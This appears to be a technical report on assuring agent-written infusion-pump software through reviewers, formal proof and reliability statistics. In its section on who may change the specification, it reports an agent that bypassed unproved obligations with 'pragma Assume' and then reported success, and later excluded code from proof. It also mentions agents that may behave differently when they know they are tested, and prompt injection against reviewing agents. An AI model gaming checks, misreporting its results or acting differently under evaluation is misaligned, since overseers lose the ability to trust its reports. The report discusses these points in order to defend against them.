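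| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own faulty programs, which added 12 cents and 29 seconds per problem. Even a small improvement would be worth that to a pump maker.

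The last two rows are less encouraging. Claude, a careful author, had already missed the faults in its ten faulty programs, and each reviewer fixed only three of the programs. Using a reviewer from another vendor did not help here, and GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs, often by replacing a sound method with a new one. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's strength relative to the author may matter more than whether it differs from the author, but ten programs are too few to settle the question. The instructions also contributed to the damage by requiring every reviewer to submit a program even if it found nothing wrong. Read-only access to the pump's code would prevent a reviewer from breaking it, though the reviewer could still raise a false alarm.

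False alarms are also a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models misjudge correct code as faulty, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse or lead a model to defend a wrong decision persuasively. Telling reviewers to assume the code is wrong, as Sumner did, might therefore lead them to find more faults but also reject more correct code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with agents. It acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to write, and proposes several reviewers, preferably on different models, that must all approve a change. This would reduce missed faults but block more correct changes. If three reviewers each independently rejected 10% of correct changes, together they would block 27%. The paper also recommends training reviewers to answer "I don't know" when unsure. On the pump,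 that answer could send the change to a person, whereas a confident approval would let it through.

### Changing the vendor, the prompt or the information

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several ways of making a reviewer more independent. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song had five errors planted in each. Claude and models from two other companies then reviewed the items.

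Using reviewers from two vendors helped somewhat. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Based on Song's counts, the correlation between the errors each review missed was about 0.31 for the mixed pair and about 0.54 for two of the Claude reviews. On code alone, the fresh copy of Claude scored higher than any reviewer from another company.

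Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had produced the work, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Hiding the original request from reviewing models made by other companies slightly raised the scores of the two weaker models and barely changed the score of the strongest.

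These figures are a rough guide at best. Song worked alone, some records of the Claude reviews have uncertain origins, and an unaudited program determined which reports matched a planted error. Song's correlations also come from single pairs of reviews.

For the pump, the information given to the reviewer probably matters more than which vendor's model it uses. For the wrong fentanyl limit, θ is 1 if every agent is given only the planner's document, however diverse the models are. A copy of the same model with the pharmacists' list would be more likely to catch the error than another vendor's model with only the planner's document.

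Tools can also change what a reviewer notices. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) studied models judging programs in COBOL, an old business language, and found that they struggled with faults that depended on several lines far apart in the code. The researchers wrote a conventional checker for more than 30 types of error and added its findings to the model's prompt as hints. This should help the model find those types of error, but the checker cannot give hints about others.

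### Three designs for the pump

The manufacturer could check the coder's work with a second agent on the same model, an agent from another vendor, or a different kind of checker, such as a compiler, fuzzer or proof tool. Two earlier faults show how these designs differ: the misplaced bracket that lets an override switch off the rate limit, and the fentanyl limit in the wrong unit.

| Second checker | What it shares with the coder | Misplaced bracket | Fentanyl limit |
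|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Training, and often instructions and documents | May catch it | Misses it if given only the plan |
| Another vendor's model | Some training material, and often documents | May catch it, perhaps more often | Misses it if given only the plan |
| Fuzzer with a rule that the pump never exceeds the limit | Only the rule and the list of limits | Very likely to catch it | Catches it if the limits come from the pharmacists' list |

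A same-model reviewer is the easiest to set up, and evidence from contest problems suggests it can still find many faults, but it is the weakest basis for claiming independence. Another vendor's model adds some diversity, but it may be a worse reviewer, and the manufacturer would have to keep two models under version control.

A fuzzer runs the program, so it cannot misread the code as a language model might. Conventional tools are also harder to deceive. A compiler, for example, ignores comments, but one hidden comment might cause every reviewing agent to approve a change, even if the agents come from different vendors. *The End of Code Review* warns that prompt injection can target reviewing agents too.

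These tools check for a much narrower range of problems than agents can, though. A compiler accepts any limit of the right type, however dangerous, and a fuzzer or proof tool checks only the rule it is given. Agents can look for problems such as a confusing alarm message or a missing requirement, so the manufacturer has good reason to use both.

To find out how much a second agent adds, the manufacturer could plant 200 realistic faults in old versions of the pump software and give them to both checkers. If each missed 20 and both missed the same 11, r would be 0.5. The estimate would be imprecise, because 11 joint misses in 200 are compatible with a true joint-miss rate of about 3% to 10%. The planted faults would also have to be as hard to find as real ones, but people tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know to look for.

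## Machine-checked proof of agent-written code

A fuzzer can try millions of combinations of drug, rate and override before it stops, but a proof covers every combination. In deductive verification, a tool turns a program and its specification into mathematical statements and tries to prove each one. Whether those statements are true doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. However, a proof establishes only the properties that somebody wrote down in the specification.

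### How deductive verification works

The programmer first gives each function a contract. A precondition states what must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and a postcondition states what the function guarantees when it finishes. The pump function that handles a request to start an infusion might have this contract:

- Precondition: the requested rate is between 0 and 999,900 micrograms an hour.
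- Postcondition: if the pump is running a drug from the table, the rate is no higher than that drug's limit. If the pump is not running, the alarm is on.

The tool then follows every path through the function and generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the code to keep its contract. Take the misplaced bracket, which lets an override switch off the rate limit. For a drug in the table, the path that starts the pump gives this obligation:

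(rate ≤ limit or override on) implies rate ≤ limit

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. It looks for a case where the left side is true and the right side is false. Here it would quickly find one, such as morphine at 50 milligrams an hour with the override on. If the solver shows that no such case exists, it has proved the obligation. If it runs out of time, the obligation remains unproved, though the code may still be right.

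The tool also generates obligations about run-time errors, such as reading past the end of the table. For example, it would report an error if the coder had stored the converted rate in a 16-bit number, because 999.9 milligrams is 999,900 micrograms, which is too large for 16 bits.

The solver cannot follow a loop separately for every possible number of passes, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. When the pump searches its table for a drug, the invariant could be "none of the rows checked so far contains this drug". This is true before the program has checked any rows, and it stays true after each pass that doesn't find the drug. If the search reaches the end, the invariant covers the whole table, so the drug is not there.

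Finding invariants and writing proofs takes people a long time. This work suits language models because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains, nobody has to trust their suggestions. Verification tools reject incorrect proofs and invariants that do not hold.

Once the solver has proved every obligation, the function cannot start any drug in the table at a rate above its limit, whatever the nurse enters. If every change of rate also goes through this function, the result covers all four trillion pairs of settings that were too many to test. However, the proof shows only that the rate stays within whatever limit is in the table. If the table mistakenly allows 200 milligrams of fentanyl an hour, every obligation still holds. Similarly, "the alarm is on" means only that the program has set a value in memory, so the proof would still hold if the loudspeaker were broken.

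### Philipp's verified security software

The most detailed account of agents working this way comes from the German security company secunet. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents there wrote and proved encryption and secure communication software using SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof, and its proof tool GNATprove.

The agent started from a written standard or description. It wrote tests and contracts, then the code with its loop invariants, and then ran the tests and GNATprove. For each unproved obligation, GNATprove returned an error message, often with a counterexample. The agent then decided whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver, and tried again. It followed a file of instructions and worked examples, which it added to after each project.

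A human supervisor chose the overall direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. The agent wrote step-by-step proofs in another tool, Isabelle/HOL, for a few obligations that the solvers could not settle.

GNATprove proved a total of 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. These totals include a hash map written by a person, with 5,039 obligations and 1,800 lines, which leaves 44,241 obligations and 75,900 lines for the agents' code. The hash map has nearly five times as many obligations per line as the agents' code, so the number of obligations is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes.

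GNATprove proved functional correctness for some modules, meaning that the code's results match a mathematical model. For most modules, it proved only the absence of run-time errors.

| Module | What GNATprove proved | Main other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hashing), AES (encryption) | Functional correctness | Official test answers |
| X25519 (key exchange) | Functional correctness | Official test answers |
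| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS (designed to resist quantum computers) | No run-time errors | Official test answers |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH (secure connections) | No run-time errors | Connections to other people's software |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parts that read incoming data, no run-time errors elsewhere | The project's own tests |
| Hash map (written by a person) | Functional correctness | The project's own tests |

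None of the secure connection modules has a proof that it follows its protocol correctly or that the protocol is secure. For the pump, a proof that the code has no run-time errors would show that the limit check never crashes, but a check that accepted every rate could also be proved free of such errors. A manufacturer that calls its software "formally verified" should therefore say which property it proved.

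Philipp estimates that this approach needs 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based only on FrodoKEM, which took a junior SPARK developer about six weeks (240 hours) by hand and six hours of supervision with this approach. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 when review and work on the instruction file are included. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model usage.

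Philipp calls this comparison illustrative, and it is a weak basis for a general estimate because it covers one module and one inexperienced developer, and both versions were proved free only of run-time errors. Cryptography also suits the method unusually well, because standards bodies publish exact descriptions and test answers. The pump maker would have to write its own specification and find a clinician to check it, and that work might take just as long as before.

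### Defects that survived proof

GNATprove had proved every obligation in the collection, but Philipp still found faults that a user would have noticed. One was in a FrodoKEM routine that packs a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest variant. The routine caused no run-time error and passed the official tests for that variant. Only the tests for the larger variants exposed the fault.

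In the SSH module, the agent put X before H when calculating the encryption keys. The standard requires a hash of K, H, X and the session identifier, in that order, where K is the shared secret, H is a summary of the opening exchange and X is a letter marking the purpose of each key. The opening exchange still succeeded, because that stage depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed when the module connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people wrote. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both would probably have had the same swap, and the test would have passed.

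Neither module had a specification of the calculation that went wrong, because GNATprove had checked only for run-time errors. Philipp's description of the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification is therefore imprecise. A full specification might have caught both faults, but only if its author read the standard correctly. An agent that misreads the order of the fields could write the same mistake into both the code and the postcondition, and GNATprove would then confirm that the two match. The same would happen with the fentanyl limit if the planner wrote the contract.

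The third problem was timing. Encryption code can return the right answer and still leak a secret key, because an attacker may be able to work out the key from how long the code takes to run. A proof that the results are correct does not cover this. Philipp added two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to the agent's loop as pass-or-fail tests, so the project has test evidence on timing but no proof. The pump's postcondition also leaves out timing. It requires the alarm to be on when the function finishes but sets no deadline, so an alarm that sounds 30 seconds late would satisfy it.

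### Who may change the specification

On the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations. It bypassed them with the command "pragma Assume", which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp changed the instruction file to forbid it. The agent then avoided proof another way, by excluding code from it in many places with the setting "SPARK_Mode => Off".

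Invented proofs do no harm, as Kleppmann argues, because the proof checker rejects them. But here the agent changed what GNATprove had to prove. An agent whose pump code contained the misplaced bracket could do the same by adding one line that assumes the rate is within the limit. The proof obligation would disappear, and the report would show nothing unproved.

Philipp still relies on written instructions and human review to prevent this, because a complete ban on excluding code would be wrong. Some parts, such as network connections, cannot be written in SPARK. A manufacturer could instead keep a list of approved assumptions and exclusions. A machine outside the agents' control would run the proof and reject any change that added to the list until a person approved the addition.

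The coder can safely edit the code, the loop invariants and the contracts of small internal functions if the tool checks them all against the main contract. It should not be able to edit the main contract's precondition or postcondition. Suppose the coder changes the precondition to "the requested rate is within the drug's limit". The function then doesn't need to check the rate, because the contract makes the caller responsible for it. If the caller is keypad software outside the proof, the rate may go unchecked.

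*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* likewise advises special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, and recommends reviewing and testing specifications. Philipp's agents wrote the specifications, the proofs and many of the tests, so the human review of the specifications was an essential safeguard.

### The proofs of 123 libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided writing new specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pre-QED* that each specification came from a fuzz harness, a small program that the library's developers had already written to let a fuzzer call the library during testing.

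The method combines a library and its harness into one program and compiles it so that memory errors cause crashes instead of passing unnoticed. Software then generates the statement that this program never crashes, and Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a tool whose small kernel checks every step. When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and has to prove a new statement about the patched program. Claude could cheat by rewriting a program so that it trivially cannot crash. To discourage this, the system penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for audit.

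This process found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and there were some targets that Claude could not prove. The guarantee for each proved target is precise:

- It covers the calls that the harness makes, through 239 entry points across the 123 libraries.
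- It covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- For those inputs, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion. Some harnesses also test a result, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file restores it, and the proof covers that too.
- It applies to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

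The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts it at 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Claude produced far more proof in far less time, about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). But comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks exaggerates the gain, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while most of Claude's library proofs show only that a program does not crash.

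A project on xv6, another small operating system, is a closer comparison. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a 1.6-million-line proof, most of it written with Claude Code, for 6,657 lines of code. The researchers did not have to read the proof, because Rocq checked it. They still planned it in detail and worked closely on the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

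Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification because it usually makes one fixed series of calls. In their invented example, a library's harness opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. A valid proof could show that this series never crashes even though the library is faulty. A program that used the library to read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file would run 16 bytes past the end.

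The pump could have a similar gap. A harness that starts one infusion and then ends would not cover a nurse changing the rate halfway through. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input into any legal series of calls, and they have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. They expect these to be harder to prove, because the proof must cover series of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. For now, they offer the harnesses as challenges for other researchers.

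In a few cases, Anthropic's project also covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. To check the interpreter against real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both, and 99.95% gave the same result. The rest were known edge cases. A pump maker could similarly test its specification by asking pharmacists which of a few hundred combinations of drug and rate the pump should refuse.

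### What credit the standards give

DO-333, the 2011 supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets aviation software developers use proof to meet some objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and developers must justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they can claim credit for the finished program only if they also show that compiling preserved that property. They must also show that the proofs cover every requirement and that no unintended code remains, because a proof produces no structural coverage figures. They must qualify the proof tool like any other checking tool whose results they rely on. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof cannot show that the program and the hardware work together.

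The equivalent for industrial systems is IEC TS 61508-3-2:2024, which is built around "assurance points". Each consists of two items, such as a specification and a program, and a mathematically provable property relating them. Using these points successfully raises confidence that the software meets its safety integrity level, and so increases its systematic capability. The scope clause does not mention any tests that a proof would replace. A note adds that a proof may be too long to write out in full and check reliably. Agents and proof checkers are reducing this obstacle, although a human assessor still could not read 600,000 lines.

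Neither document covers medical devices, but the pump maker could use them as a model. Proof would be strongest for the comparison between rate and limit, which is short and easy to specify. A proof could reduce the testing of that comparison but would not justify fewer trials of the alarm on a ward.

### What must still be trusted

Every proof depends on things outside it. For the pump, there are at least five.

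| What the proof depends on | How it could fail on the pump |
|---|---|
| Specification | The fentanyl limit is in the wrong unit |
| Compiler | The machine code omits a comparison that is in the source code |
| Hardware model | The real processor handles a calculation differently from the model |
| Proof tool | A fault makes the tool accept a false statement |
| Unverified interfaces | The keypad software sends 500 when the nurse typed 50.0 |

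The specification is probably the largest of these risks for agent-written code. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but Philipp and Lim et al. reach the same view from their own work. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that proof tools can read. Similarly, the manufacturer could generate the limits in the pump's contract from the pharmacists' list of limits and units.

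Philipp's proofs cover the source code, but the compiler that translated it has not been proved correct. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) starts from known faults that make LLVM, a widely used compiler system, produce machine code with the wrong meaning, and uses an agent to look for valid Rust programs that trigger them. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this risk by proving the compiled program correct. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that the security company Zellic is doing the same for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

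A proof of the compiled program relies more heavily on the model of the processor, which can also be wrong. The xv6 researchers found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the RISC-V model they used. Their proof tool, Rocq, checks every proof step in its kernel, which limits the risk from faults in the tool, but the kernel itself runs on an ordinary compiler, operating system and computer. GNATprove normally relies on large solvers instead, so its users must trust more software.

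Philipp's proofs assume that the unproved code that the proved code relies on, such as the source of random numbers, satisfies its contract. The pump's proof would make the same assumption about the keypad software. The function could check that the rate lies between 0 and 999,900 micrograms an hour, which would catch an impossible value but not a 500 that should have been 50.0. The program also interfaces with the motor, and only a flow sensor or measurements on a real pump can confirm that the motor delivers the requested rate.

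## How much testing would show that an agent team is reliable

The manufacturer needs many trials, not just measurements on one pump, to estimate how rarely pumps fail or how rarely an agent team writes a dangerous change. It could estimate the team's rate by having the team make thousands of changes and checking every one, and the pumps' rate by running finished pumps for thousands of hours. A good result in one trial does not guarantee a good result in the other.

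### Dangerous changes and product failures

A team's dangerous-change rate is the share of its changes that would create a hazard if installed. A product's failure rate is how often the finished pump does something dangerous, per hour of use or per demand on a safety function such as the limit check.

Suppose one of a team's last 1,000 changes was dangerous. How often the pump fails depends on how often its users trigger the fault. If the fault is in the fentanyl limit, the pump accepts every excessive fentanyl entry. If the fault appears only when a nurse changes drugs in the same second that the battery takes over from the mains, the pump might run for decades without causing harm. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000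 years of running.

Faults also build up as the team keeps working. If 1 change in 100,000 introduces a dangerous fault, a pump whose software has been changed 100 times has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing at least one.

A record of good products is also weak evidence that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. An observer who starts with no opinion about that chance and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successful projects, the chance that the next one falls short is still 1 in 22.

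### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose each change has the same probability p of being dangerous, whatever happened with the others. The probability that n changes in a row are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 series of n trials would have no failures.

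| Checked changes, none dangerous | Dangerous-change rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

To show that no more than one change in 100,000 is dangerous, the manufacturer therefore needs to check about 300,000 changes and find no dangerous ones. If it finds one, it needs to check about 474,000. No human team could produce enough changes for this test, but agents might. At the pace of Copilot Cowork's busy day in October, they would produce 300,000 in about eight months. Checking those changes is harder, because at an hour each it would take one person 150 years of full-time work.

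If a product in continuous use fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs t hours without failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 0.05 when t is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is 340,000 years for one pump, or 34 years for 10,000 pumps running day and night.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

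### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 argued that better testing methods could not close this gap. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure.

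Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found so far. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.0008 as researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed. But the later bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

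Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing reveals frequent faults early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. A repair can also add a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

They also give a rule for predicting reliability from failure-free testing. If a system has run for a given number of hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same number again without failure. A 50:50 chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

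Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. The pump's limit check may qualify. Suppose a nurse enters a dangerous rate on a given pump once a month, or about every 730 hours. One missed alarm in a billion hours is then one miss in about 1.4 million such entries. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to simulate 4.1 million of these entries without a miss, which would take under five days at ten a second. However, they must check each result against the pharmacists' list, not the pump's own table. The exception would not cover the motor control, which may process new readings many times a second.

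Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that declined to set numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. IEC 61508 does highly recommend probabilistic testing when validating a SIL 4 system, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

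Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software does not need to be as reliable. At the time, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. A mechanical flow restrictor on a pump could likewise lower the reliability that its software has to demonstrate.

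### What prior evidence can add

Before any trial, an assessor may know that the code is short, that a proof covers the comparison, or that a qualified tool checks the table. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But few people could justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended.

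In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor need state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no dangerous fault". The method then finds the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to this problem.

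Let q be the assessor's confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, with no claim about how bad it is otherwise. After any number of clean demands, their solution simplifies to a guaranteed chance of handling the same number again of

2√q / (1 + √q).

This gives 83% for q = 0.5 and 97% for q = 0.9, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion. At q = 0 the guarantee is zero, because the assessor has given no reason to exclude the worst priors.

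Prior belief also strongly affects how much testing is needed. Suppose the manufacturer wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad report that a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only a few facts from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the software has no faults, it falls to about 160.

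With so little testing, most of the assurance comes from the 90%, so the assessor needs strong grounds for it. A proof of the comparison might provide some, if the specification is right. A single failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the software has a fault, and the guaranteed chance drops to zero.

An agent team needs a different prior, since nobody could seriously believe that its dangerous-change rate is exactly zero. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what follows from an expert's partial beliefs. If an expert is 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the remaining 1% leaves open the possibility that every change is dangerous. The worst-case chance that the next change is dangerous is therefore about 1 in 100. After 1,000 changes have been checked and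 none found dangerous, that worst case falls to about 1 in 73,000.

That requires far less testing than 300,000 trials, but the expert must have a reason to be 99% sure. The team's record could provide that reason only after as many trials, but the controls around the team might provide it with fewer. If the agents can change only the table of limits, and a qualified program compares each new table with the pharmacists' list, the expert has an engineering reason to expect few dangerous changes to get through.

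Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) concludes that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety.

### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

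The 3/n bound assumes representative tasks, independent trials, complete detection of faults and an unchanged team. Agents make all four harder to satisfy.

The trial tasks should match the real work in kind and proportion. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert results between environments. A pump maker does not have 300,000 past changes to its own software, so most of its trial tasks would have to come from other software. Ordinary web code, for example, rarely contains notes about doses in micrograms.

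The team's success in other companies' software has the same weakness as evidence. Industrial standards allow "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a product's service history. But *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that most of these arguments are based on elementary probability models that lead to very restrictive requirements.

Agents may also recognise a trial and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's figures on this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If awareness of a test makes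 agents more careful, a clean trial record will overstate their safety at work. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the team's real jobs, chosen only after the agents have finished them.

Test results are not independent when tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 300,000 changes consist of 3,000 groups of 100 near-copies, and the team gets each group either all right or all wrong. The manufacturer then has only 3,000 separate results, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

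*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can include dependence between tests in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor should eventually become less confident in the software as more tests pass without a failure. A very long series of passes might mean that the software is reliable, or that each result mostly repeats the one before.

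The bound also assumes that somebody notices every dangerous change. If the checkers catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so catching half doubles the number of trials needed. More trials can make up for the missed faults if those faults are a random mixture. But if the checkers never catch a particular kind of fault, such as a unit that the planner misread, no number of trials will put a limit on how often it occurs. Adding more checking agents may not help much if they all miss that kind of fault.

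Finally, the team must stay the same throughout the trial. At 1,000 checked changes a day, the trial lasts 300 days, and the vendor may well replace the model in that time. The manufacturer will also want to improve the agents' instructions whenever it finds a dangerous change. Restarting the count from zero after each fix gives a poor team repeated chances to pass by luck. A team whose true rate is 1 dangerous change in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing each attempt at 300,000 clean changes. If the fixes don't lower that rate, the team will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts.

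Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule for products, in which assessors keep the failure in the record and assume the fix made no difference. With their uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

### What to repeat after a change to the team

A trial measures the performance of a model together with its tools and surrounding software. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) cites evidence that the interface between an agent and its computer can materially affect the agent's performance. Strictly speaking, changing any part of this setup creates a new team that has not been tested.

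Changing the agent team does not alter a build already installed in the pumps, so tests and proofs of that build remain valid. The manufacturer must, however, renew its evidence about the team.

| What changes | What the manufacturer must repeat |
|---|---|
| The model in any role | All trials of the team, and any test of whether its checkers miss the same faults |
| One agent's instructions | All trials of the team, because nobody can list every behaviour that new wording affects |
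| A tool the agents use, such as a code search | All trials, unless the manufacturer can show which kinds of task never use the tool |
| A tool that judges the trials, such as the pump simulator | The judging of all saved changes, but not the agents' work |
| The team's roles or order of work | All trials of the team, because results for single agents do not add up to a result for the team |

Repeating 300,000 trials every time the manufacturer rewords an instruction is impractical. Old results can serve as prior evidence only if the assessor has reason to believe the new team is no worse than the old one. A few hundred repeated trials could catch a large decline, but 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To support a strong statistical claim, the manufacturer would have to change the team rarely and in batches.

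The manufacturer would also need to know which results are out of date. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes giving each item of evidence a version number and a list of the inputs used to produce it, with their versions. For an agent team, the list would include the model, instructions, tools and roles. A program could then flag every result that depends on something the manufacturer has since changed.

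### Whether benchmark scores predict acceptable work

Coding benchmarks are the most familiar tests of agents. SWE-bench uses 2,294 reported problems from real projects on GitHub and scores each fix with hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which developers screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. An agent that solved all 500 would show a failure rate below 0.6%, or 1 in 167, which is 600 times too high to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. This calculation also assumes that any fix that passes the tests is acceptable.

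A fix that passes a benchmark's tests is often not good enough to merge, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the 47 human-written fixes they also reviewed, all of which the projects had actually merged, so METR scaled the models' results to that figure. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

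Some rejections were for style or the project's conventions, which matter less to a patient. Others were for faults the tests had missed, where a fix didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may differ for current agents.

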